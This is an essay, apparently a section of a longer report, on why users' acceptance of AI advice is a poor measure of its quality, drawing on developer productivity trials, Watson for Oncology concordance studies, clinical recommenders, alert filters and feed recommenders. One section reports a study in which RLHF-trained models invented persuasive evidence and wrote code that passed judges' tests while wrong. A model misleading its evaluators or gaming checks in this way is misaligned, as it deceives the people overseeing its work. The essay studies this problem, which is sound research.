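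Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial to see whether developers can tell how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24% and believed afterward that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

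The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This is understandable, because someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Judging the value AI adds requires the same comparison, which is a problem for any measure that relies on users to sense that value.

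The slowdown result is out of date, since it comes from tools of the first half of 2025, used by developers who knew their code unusually well. METR (2026), the research organization that ran the trial, began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (confidence interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 newcomers were an estimated 4% faster (confidence interval: 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason, so the experiment missed much of the work where AI helps most.

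Those choices may reflect some knowledge. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that holds up, developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

Self-reports have meanwhile become much more positive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. A programmer may accept a lot of good code for a dashboard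 like that. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. The current size of that gap is unclear. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared developers' estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

### When approval becomes the target

All of these studies looked at advisers as they were. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on approval changes an adviser by applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to two small language models.

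One model read long passages, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, the ten student programmers had ten minutes per program, and all earned more for correct verdicts.

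| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the formula, f rose by 18 to 24 points and q stayed about the same. The judges were making an effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that could pass all of a judge's three to five tests while being wrong.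 When the researchers trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough of the story to determine the right answer. The reward models hadn't seen the story at all. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly because the reward models can't detect its errors and it lacks the necessary text, so training can improve little besides how persuasive it sounds. The programming setup also cut off some of the problems, though less severely.

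Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences, giving both the model and its judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, but accuracy stayed close to chance when they kept those changes and cut the stories again. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that the restriction was realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

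The critics seem right that the experiment can't show what ordinary training does. But they reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Together, the two experiments suggest that the effect of training on predicted approval depends a great deal on whether the judge can check the answers. This training improved the answers when the judge had the evidence, and mainly made them sound better when it didn't.

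### Can people spot the errors of newer systems?

A more recent test comes close to measuring both s and f. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. Its developers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If we count every output they didn't object to as accepted, s is 0.90 and f is 0.56, so s − f is 0.34.

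These experts would accept 83% of the advice from an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If the adviser improved until it was right 90% of the time, they would accept 87%, so a ten-point gain in accuracy would raise acceptance by less than four points. Suppose instead that its accuracy stayed at 80% but its errors became more convincing, and f rose by 24 points, about as much as in the reading experiments of Wen and colleagues. Acceptance would then rise to 88%. A company that A/B tested these two versions and looked only at acceptance would choose the one with more errors.

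The experts' revisions were even less informative than their stated views. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct output. Many evidently recognized a problem, or agreed with a correct output, but left their rating unchanged.

Polished writing also makes errors easier to miss. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal qualifying exam. Their legal reasoning on the written judgment was less than 40% accurate on average, yet the examiners thought non-experts could mistake the best drafts for professional work. They didn't test this on non-experts, and the models in the exam, including GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones.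 Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, but those that remain may well be harder to see.

### What makes acceptance more or less reliable

Expertise should widen the gap between s and f, and sometimes it does. In the kidney-alert study, reviewers found 32.9% of physicians' overrides appropriate, compared with 22.1% of nurse practitioners'. But experts have to consider the advice for their knowledge to help. Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI recommendations regardless of quality, while novices relied too much on wrong ones. In both groups, acceptance would be a poor measure of the advice's quality. The 2025 programming trial also showed that knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee a good sense of how much the advice helped.

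The effort of checking probably matters more. A user who can settle the question with a quick test, as a clinician can by raising a patient's legs, has a reason to do it and learns from the result. Most advice takes longer to verify than to accept. Quick checks can also mislead if they are incomplete. The student programmers' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests, but only at 0.49 with whether it was correct. By Goodhart's law, passing the easy tests becomes even weaker evidence of correctness once a model trains on them.

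Acceptance is also a weaker signal of quality because users nearly always respond before they know how the advice turned out. Some results arrive soon enough to correct a mistake. One intensive-care clinician described giving fluids and watching for an hour or two to see whether they worked. But a patient's survival depends on a whole series of treatments, and it becomes known long after each recommendation was logged as accepted or rejected. Similarly, a bug in a program can surface months after a user accepted the code.

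Some users accept nearly everything without looking, which raises the acceptance rate and makes it less sensitive to the quality of the advice. Suppose half of an adviser's users judge carefully, accepting 90% of good suggestions and 30% of bad ones, and the other half accept everything. The difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions, s − f, is 0.6 among the careful users but 0.3 in the pooled data, so the pooled acceptance rate is half as sensitive to quality. If 70% of the suggestions are good, the acceptance rate is 72% among the careful users and 86% across both groups, even though the advice is the same.

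## What has happened in medicine?

IBM promoted a cancer treatment advice system by citing how often it matched oncologists' decisions. Researchers trained other systems to recommend what doctors usually order, and at least one hospital system hid reminders that clinicians were likely to ignore. There is fairly good evidence that these practices favor advice close to what doctors already do. There is much less evidence that advice has drifted over time or that patients have been harmed as a result.

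### Selling a cancer adviser on agreement

After hospital staff entered a cancer patient's details, IBM's Watson for Oncology sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, republished from the health news site STAT, reports that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center in New York, trained the system on their own treatment preferences, not on which treatments had kept patients alive longest. Watson was therefore close to a copy of one hospital's practice, and doctors who already worked that way could learn little from it. Doctors elsewhere might learn a lot, or might get advice that didn't suit local patients.

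Most of the public research on Watson measured concordance, which is how often the system's advice on past cases matched what oncologists had chosen. At the time of STAT's investigation, all but one of the studies came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among their authors, or both. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* says the measure is appealing because agreement with human experts "would be reassuring to clinicians".

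The result IBM promoted most came from Bengaluru, India. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson in 2016. A hospital's tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, had recommended treatment for these cases between 2014 and 2016. According to IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, Watson's recommendations agreed with the board's original ones in 73% of cases. The board then reconsidered the cases where they differed, and agreement rose to 90%. The final figure in the published paper is 93%.

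The board had good reason to look again, since treatments and guidelines had changed in the meantime. IBM took the increase in agreement as a sign that Watson had kept up with the science. But Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out that the board reconsidered only the disagreements. It might also have changed its mind about cases where it had agreed with Watson, but nobody reopened those. Agreement could therefore only rise or stay the same, and even random changes of mind would have raised it.

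The effect could be large. Watson and the board originally agreed on about 466 of the 638 cases. If the board had moved away from Watson's advice in a tenth of those cases, the final agreement rate would have been about 86% instead of 93%.

The definition of agreement also raised the concordance rate. A case counted as a match if the board's choice appeared under either "recommended" or "for consideration". Coiera notes that the paper doesn't report how many treatments Watson listed for consideration, and a long enough list would match almost anything. When only "recommended" treatments are counted, the rate in the original comparison falls to 46%. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, puts the final rate on that stricter definition at 62%. The same study can therefore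 support a concordance rate of 46%, 62%, 73% or 93%.

Some of Watson's performance may have come from the two oncology fellows who read the records and entered the data. Coiera found no test of whether they would have coded the same case in the same way. The study also left out several types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

Agreement was much lower in some groups. IBM reported 45% for metastatic cancer, and HMP Global Learning Network reported 35% for HER2-negative cases. IBM said Watson "wasn't wrong" in the metastatic cases but had often made well-reasoned recommendations that doctors overrode because of a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many of these patients, but IBM counted high agreement in Watson's favor without counting low agreement against it, so the measure couldn't reveal a bad product.

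### Why agreement doesn't show benefit

A concordance rate leaves open whether the doctors or the system chose well. There are four simple possibilities:

| Do they agree? | Whose choice is good? | What happens if doctors follow the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both | Patients get the good treatment they would have had anyway |
| Yes | Neither | Patients get the same poor treatment, and doctors feel more confident in it |
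| No | The system's | Patients do better |
| No | The doctors' | Patients do worse |

An adviser can change treatment only when it disagrees with the oncologist, so any improvement in treatment choice has to come from cases that lower the concordance rate. A hospital that buys the adviser with the highest concordance therefore gets the one with the least room to change its decisions, for better or worse. High concordance can still be useful as a basic check, because an adviser that disagreed with competent oncologists about nearly everything would probably be defective.

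Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, decided whether to buy Watson by comparing its advice with the hospital's own practice in a 2017 trial on 31 virtual patients. The advice matched for about a third of them, was somewhat similar for another third and was completely different for the rest. The hospital decided not to buy the system. Its doctors complained that Watson relied too heavily on American studies and gave too little weight to large European ones. The hospital may have been right to refuse it, but the pilot compared two sets of preferences without testing which served patients better.

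Several pilots in South Korean hospitals also found low agreement, around 40%, and the hospitals showed little interest in adopting Watson for everyday care. But the Korean results in Wu and colleagues' review vary widely, from 23.2% in one breast cancer study to 92.7% in a study of prostate, bladder and kidney cancers. Here too, the rate depended on how agreement was defined. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gachon Gil Medical Center, where 41.5% of the doctors' choices were among Watson's recommended treatments. Including treatments "for consideration" raised the figure to 87.7%. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reports corresponding figures of 46.4% and 87% for patients at the same hospital.

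A low rate of agreement between Watson and doctors can mean that Watson's advice is out of date, as in a South Korean case that Wu and colleagues reviewed. When the country's national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs for advanced colorectal cancer, doctors started using them, but Watson continued to favor older chemotherapy. Its agreement with doctors in metastatic cases fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

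In a Chinese study of metastatic breast cancer, Watson agreed with the tumor board in only 27.5% of cases. They disagreed most often about chemotherapy, but in about 40% of the disagreements, Watson had recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs that China had not yet approved. Those recommendations may have been medically sound, but doctors couldn't act on them. A developer who saw only the two concordance rates could not tell that Watson needed newer medical knowledge in South Korea and information about drug availability in China.

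A few studies also compared survival. In one study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The match may not have caused this large difference. Doctors often give frail patients gentler treatment than guidelines suggest, so the patients whose treatment differed from Watson's advice may already have been sicker. Wu and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

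### A better comparison

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, tried to find out who was right when Watson and doctors disagreed. They compared 313 treatments given by doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand with the treatments Watson recommended. The two were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of the hospital's own oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which treatment came from Watson.

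| Panel's verdict when the treatments differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both equally acceptable | 21 |
| Watson's treatment preferred, or the only acceptable one | 37 |
| Doctor's treatment preferred, or the only acceptable one | 61 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

The panel sided with the doctor more often than with Watson, but it favored Watson in a quarter of the disagreements. For example, it preferred Watson's choice of a newer targeted drug for one patient with advanced lung cancer. A study that measured only how often Watson agreed with doctors would have counted all 37 of those cases against Watson, although they are the ones in which its advice could have helped most.

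Even this comparison depended on local practice, because the panel defined an acceptable treatment as one that complied with the hospital's own practices. Unusual but better advice could therefore have failed. By the same standard, the panel judged the doctors' own treatments unacceptable in 47 of the 313 pairs, perhaps because the hospital's practices had changed before the panel met. IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors. The authors acknowledge that concordance studies lack a reliable standard for the right treatment, and that doctors' imperfect decisions are part of the reason for building such systems.

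### Adapting Watson to local practice

IBM told STAT that hospitals could adjust Watson for local differences in treatment, drug availability and cost, and that it had introduced tools to make such changes cheaper. Bumrungrad, for instance, added Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer because its oncologists used those instead of American ones.

The doctors there weren't very interested in the result. The program's manager summed up their reaction as "this treatment is our own treatment, we know that". They had taught the system their practice, and it recommended that practice back to them. This is the clearest real example of a system giving its users advice they already agree with and learn nothing from.

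The changes don't quite fit the definition of conformist drift used here, because there is no sign that IBM or the hospital made them to raise concordance. Local adaptation can also be necessary. A recommendation for a drug that patients can't get is useless, and Wu and colleagues argue that cancer advisers need to reflect local guidelines and insurance coverage. But agreement rises whether a change removes impractical advice or unfamiliar advice.

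The same adapted system may have been much more useful elsewhere. The Bumrungrad manager told STAT that doctors at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. If those doctors would otherwise have had to rely on little cancer training, the system could have greatly improved their treatment decisions. But they were also poorly placed to notice its mistakes. The manager, whose company owned most of the hospital, gave no patient outcomes.

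A small American experiment reviewed by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they had seen its advice. Among oncologists with little experience of breast cancer, agreement rose from 62.5% without the advice to 87.9% with it. So whether Watson merely recommended what doctors would have done anyway depended on who was using it. The specialists are a better test of whether its advice added anything new, and by this measure it didn't change their decisions.

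A system that usually agrees with doctors can also give useful advice about something else. MATE, a British system for breast cancer, matched the tumor board's treatment decisions in 93.2% of cases but found 61% more patients eligible for clinical trials. Some systems also help doctors follow guidelines more often, which is an improvement if the guidelines are good. After a French hospital introduced OncoDoc2, the share of its breast cancer decisions that followed guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a similar result for Watson, in which a tumor board changed its decision in 5% of complex cases and guideline adherence rose from 89% to 97%.

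Researchers now apply the same measure to chatbots. Fifteen of the studies in Wu and colleagues' review tested general-purpose language models, and agreement ranged from 16% for ChatGPT-3.5 in one breast cancer study to 93% for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in a prostate cancer study. Those models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures matter little now, but the choice of measure matters more as models improve. An adviser that made better decisions than the tumor board would score less than 100%, and each further improvement on the board's decisions would lower its score.

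### Learning from what doctors order

Some medical AI systems give conformist advice because they are trained to imitate doctors. Jonathan Chen and colleagues at Stanford (a different Chen from the one behind the shingles filter) built OrderRex, which works much like an online store's "customers who bought this also bought" list. It learns from hospital records which tests, drugs and other orders tend to occur together. When a doctor starts ordering for a new patient, it suggests what doctors ordered next in similar cases.

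Atlas of Science reports that, in tests, OrderRex's suggestions predicted doctors' later orders better than a generic "best-seller" list of the most common orders did. The same technique could also use information from the first day in the hospital to predict which patients would die within 30 days or soon need life support. But common practice may not be good practice, and OrderRex's developers acknowledged that their method assumes doctors' combined decisions tend toward the right ones. They also noted that the measure of success matters, because predicting likely orders is a different task from finding interesting ones.

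A later system, *ClinicNet*, also aimed to predict what a clinician would order, and did so more accurately than both earlier methods and checklists written by hospital committees. Accurate prediction is useful if it saves typing or reminds a tired doctor of an order they would normally make, but it doesn't show whether that order is worth making.

One obvious remedy is to learn only from the best doctors. Chen's group tested this with hospital records from 2010 to 2013. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the number of patients who died within 30 days with the expected number. They found 397 clinicians with unusually low mortality and 110 with unusually high mortality. They then trained separate recommenders on matched patients of the low-mortality clinicians, the high-mortality clinicians and all clinicians.

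They compared the resulting lists of orders with clinical guidelines for six common reasons for admission. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the system ranks an order from the reference list above one that isn't on it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the order list | Agreement with guidelines | Prediction of orders for patients who did better than expected |
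|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital's own order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The crowd did as well as or better than the doctors with the best results. This suggests that learning from ordinary practice need not produce mediocre advice. If individual doctors make different mistakes, averaging over many doctors can remove a lot of the error.

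The crowd model's advantage may be partly or entirely due to extra data, since it learned from 5,230 patients and the low-mortality model from only 1,046. Neither test measured what happened to patients after a doctor followed the suggestions. One compared the suggestions with guidelines, which reflect expert consensus, and the other scored the models on predicting what doctors had ordered for patients who happened to do well. The experiment suggests that the crowd is a decent source of standard care, but it doesn't show whether a system that learns from the crowd could improve on that care.

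A model trained to predict patient outcomes can end up predicting doctors' opinions. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data and records of what clinicians had done, such as charges for tests. Using charges from the first day, the models predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of models that used full medical records. A charge for a heart-damage test, for example, is informative partly because doctors order the test when they already suspect a heart attack. A system that relies on such clues can be very accurate without giving doctors any information beyond what they already suspected.

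These systems imitate doctors' past decisions, so their advice starts close to prevailing practice without any drift. They could drift further toward it if doctors accepted their suggestions and developers retrained them on the resulting records, because each round would make common orders appear even more common. This is a prediction, since the tests of OrderRex and ClinicNet used records of past care.

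### Hiding alerts that doctors would ignore

Alert filters go further than recommenders in withholding advice, because they use a prediction of the clinician's response to decide what the clinician sees. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have designed models of override behavior to suppress or audit overrides rather than to learn from them. In the New York shingles pilot, the filter hid about 44% of reminders, and vaccine orders did not clearly drop.

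That is a good result if the aim is to interrupt clinicians less, but a filter can also hide alerts that clinicians should have followed. Suppose clinicians see 1,000 alerts and accept 50. A filter hides 500 of them, including 5 that clinicians would have accepted. Clinicians then accept 45 of the remaining 500, so the acceptance rate rises from 5% to 9%.

The immediate loss is small, since clinicians would have ignored 495 of the 500 hidden alerts anyway. But ignored alerts aren't necessarily wrong. In the kidney-alert study, reviewers found only 29.4% of sampled overrides appropriate. If that proportion applied here, clinicians should have followed about 350 of the hidden alerts. Hiding them removes the evidence that something needs fixing, such as a badly worded alert or a clinician who needs training.

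Because the shingles model took each clinician's past responses into account, the clinicians who ignored the most reminders could also be the ones who stopped receiving them. That is sensible if they had good reasons for ignoring reminders, but otherwise their patients lose any remaining chance that the next reminder would work. The pilot was too short to measure such effects, and it didn't follow patients to see who later got shingles.

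### Learning from overrides

Singh and colleagues think that developers should learn from overrides only after working out why they happened. Their 2026 paper describes three hypothetical clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium level and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it by himself, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The third accepts without much thought, because she accepts almost every recommendation.

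Counting votes gives two in favor and one against, but only the internist's response reveals much about whether the recommendation suits the patient.

The paper sorts overrides into five types, which call for different changes:

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should update |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the system doesn't | The patient hasn't been taking their medication | The system's information about patients |
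| The clinician disagrees on the same information | The patient's potassium is too high | The estimated value of the recommendation |
| The clinician has no time or staff | There is no time for counseling at this visit | Nothing |
| A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | They have never started this drug | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

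Clinicians rarely say why they override a recommendation, so the system has to infer their reasons from patterns. In one of the paper's illustrations, experienced internists override the recommendation for a heart drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. The overall rate of 55% makes the recommendation look doubtful, but the breakdown suggests that it is usually right and that less experienced clinicians need help with it.

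The proposed remedy for suppression bias is to train two models together. A reward model estimates how good each action is for a given patient, and a capability model estimates how skilled each clinician is in a particular area of medicine. Capability, written κ, runs from 0 to 1. When the system updates the reward model, it gives each clinician's response the weight

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where β₀ is the weight every response gets and β₁ determines how much extra weight capability adds. If a clinician often overrides a good recommendation because of low capability, the system can keep making it and add support, such as a dosing plan or a checklist of lab values.

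Whether this makes the system favor the heart drug depends on the numbers. Suppose the 35 doctors out of 50 who reject the drug have a capability of 0.2, and the 15 who accept it have 0.9. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 2, each rejection gets a weight of 1.4 and each acceptance 2.8. The rejections still outweigh the acceptances, by 49 to 42, so the system still learns that referral is better. With β₁ = 4, the weights are 1.8 and 4.6, and the acceptances outweigh the rejections by 69 to 63. Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to suppression bias "by construction", but in this example it is robust only if β₁ is large enough.

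There is a mismatch in the model of behavior too. The paper gives the probability that a clinician accepts a recommendation r as

P(accept) = σ(β(κ) · [R(r) − R(default)])

where R is the true value of an action and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and is above one half whenever its input is positive. If the recommendation is better than the default, the bracket is positive. Since β(κ) is always positive as well, every clinician should accept more than half the time. Low capability makes responses more random in this formula, but it can't make 70% or 80% of clinicians reject a good recommendation. Their reluctance would need its own term, such as a cost for attempting something unfamiliar.

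A deeper problem is that the system estimates a clinician's capability by how well the current reward model predicts their decisions, so clinicians can be rated as capable merely for agreeing with the model. If the reward model has already learned from the majority that referral is better, clinicians who refer patients will look capable, those who start the drug will look incapable, and the next update will give the referrers more weight.

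Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity. They propose starting with rough estimates of capability based on credentials and experience, and rejecting any reward model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. The safeguard therefore depends mainly on outcomes, which are hard to interpret because doctors treat sicker patients differently and a patient may improve for reasons unrelated to the recommended drug. Some outcomes also go unrecorded, for example when patients change insurers.

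The paper names other ways the approach could fail. If the most experienced clinicians share a bad habit, giving their responses more weight would spread the habit faster. And once the system stops making a recommendation, all the conventional signs of performance can look good. Clinicians reject few recommendations, the models stabilize, and the few patients who needed the missing recommendation appear only as unexplained deteriorations. Capability weighting doesn't solve this, because there are no new responses to weight.

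How doctors are paid also affects their decisions. Under fee-for-service, which pays for each visit or procedure, a referral brings in money and moves some of the risk to the cardiologist, so a doctor who is able to start the drug may refer the patient anyway. A system trained on such doctors' decisions would learn the effects of the payment scheme along with their medical judgment. Singh and colleagues conclude that outcome-based contracts are necessary for learning a reward that serves patients. They work for a company, Altitude, and developed the framework in a deployment under such contracts, so they have an interest in that conclusion, though the incentive problem they describe is real.

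Their paper also contains the closest thing to a report of conformist drift in medicine. They write that during the company's early attempts to improve recommendations using clinicians' feedback, some "gradually disappeared" because the clinicians overriding them lacked the capability to carry them out. If so, suppression bias has already happened in a working system. But the paper doesn't include a count of the recommendations that disappeared, a comparison with a system trained differently, or patient outcomes. Its 35 doctors and override rates by experience are illustrations rather than data, and the company has not yet published its validation of the framework.

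Training on acceptance could plausibly cause a system to gradually lose good recommendations, but only one report supports this, and it gives no figures. The better-documented cases involve other mechanisms. IBM promoted Watson on its agreement with doctors, and a Danish hospital rejected it for lack of agreement, but neither fact shows that Watson's advice changed as a result. Order recommenders imitated doctors from the start. The shingles filter removed reminders on purpose, and its developers measured the effect on vaccine orders.

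### Trials that measured more than acceptance

Randomized trials can measure separately whether doctors follow advice and whether patients benefit. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis* (Walker and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalized children, in a trial of more than 17,000 hospital stays. In the group that used the model, specialists reviewed the children at highest risk and could advise their doctors to start a drug that prevents clots. The doctors followed about a quarter of these recommendations, and the group did not have significantly fewer clots than the group that received usual care.

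The system didn't help as it was used, but the trial doesn't show whether its advice was bad. Suppose the drug would have prevented 40% of the clots among the children for whom specialists recommended it. If doctors followed a quarter of the recommendations, and the children they treated were typical of that group, the drug would have prevented only about 10%. Clots are rare in children, so even a large trial could miss an effect of that size. This is the best argument for caring about acceptance, since good advice helps few patients when doctors rarely follow it. But a developer could also raise acceptance by recommending the drug only when doctors were already inclined to give it, which wouldn't prevent many more clots.

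*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The study compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal based on the severity of any problem it detects, and the clinician decides how to respond.

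Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These results are much stronger evidence of value than an acceptance rate, because the comparison group shows roughly what clinicians would have done without the advice. They also show that clinicians can be willing to use an adviser that changes their decisions.

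The study also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red signal still showing, which is close to a measure of acceptance. It was about 20% with the tool and 40% in the comparison group, where the system ran in the background but clinicians couldn't see its warnings. That difference alone could just mean that clinicians had learned how to clear the warnings. The doctors' reviews make that less likely, though they relied on the clinicians' notes, which the tool may also have improved. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial with patient outcomes as the main measure.

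## What has happened in content recommendation?

A social media feed is an AI adviser that can make hundreds of suggestions a day. Users accept a suggestion by clicking, watching or replying, and reject it by scrolling on. Platforms openly rank posts by how likely users are to respond, so conformist drift should be easier to find here than in hospitals. It appears easily in simulations, where recommenders that learn from responses to their own suggestions make people's choices more alike than their tastes are. Experiments with real users fit this pattern less clearly. Ranking by engagement favors posts that are already popular, but it also favors angry and partisan ones, and it can change what people think.

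### How a feed learns from clicks and viewing time

A feed predicts how the user will respond to each post it could show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. The feed combines such predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Users' responses then become training data for the next round of predictions.

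A recommendation system can reward a post for angry replies as well as friendly ones. A reply therefore doesn't show that the user accepted the post, whereas a doctor who places a recommended order has at least gone along with the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth 1 point and a reply is worth 10. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A political insult has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and ranks higher, even though fewer people like it.

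The training data also cover only what the feed has shown. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of comedy clips and has never seen a documentary on the platform. There is a 10% chance that they would click on half of all documentaries and a 90% chance that they would click on none, so the predicted click rate for documentaries is 5%. A feed that always shows the item with the highest predicted rate will never show this user a documentary, so it will never collect data on whether the user likes them. Suppression bias leaves the same kind of gap in a clinic's data.

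A feed that planned further ahead would explore, meaning it would show some items to learn about the user. By showing ten documentaries, it would lose 2.5 clicks on average. If the user turned out to like them, the feed could gain 200 clicks over the next 1,000 items. The chance of that is 10%, so the average gain is 20 clicks. Maximizing acceptance over a long period can therefore favor unfamiliar suggestions, which may also please the user more in the long run. Feeds favor familiar items partly because they maximize the next click.

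### The feedback loop in a simulation

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a recommender that keeps learning from choices it has influenced. Each of the 100 users gets a fixed value from each item and can judge most of that value in advance. Ten new items appear in every round, and each user picks one item they haven't had before. The choice depends on how good an item looks and how high it is on the recommender's list. An item in tenth place has to look about six times as good as the top item to be chosen instead.

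They tested four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches items' tags to a user's profile, and one relies on what the user's contacts chose. The fourth, matrix factorization, infers hidden tastes from the pattern of who chose what. For comparison, they added a recommender that orders items at random and an ideal one with access to every item's true value to each user.

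One version of the simulation trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. The other trained them after ten rounds and retrained them in each of the remaining 90, using all the choices so far.

To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one had consumed. If two users have each consumed 50 items and 25 are the same, the score is 25/75, or one third. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they compared this score with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

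When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed the overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing over the rounds. Randomly paired users also became too similar, especially when the system ranked by popularity. The simulated users therefore became more like both their nearest neighbors and the population as a whole.

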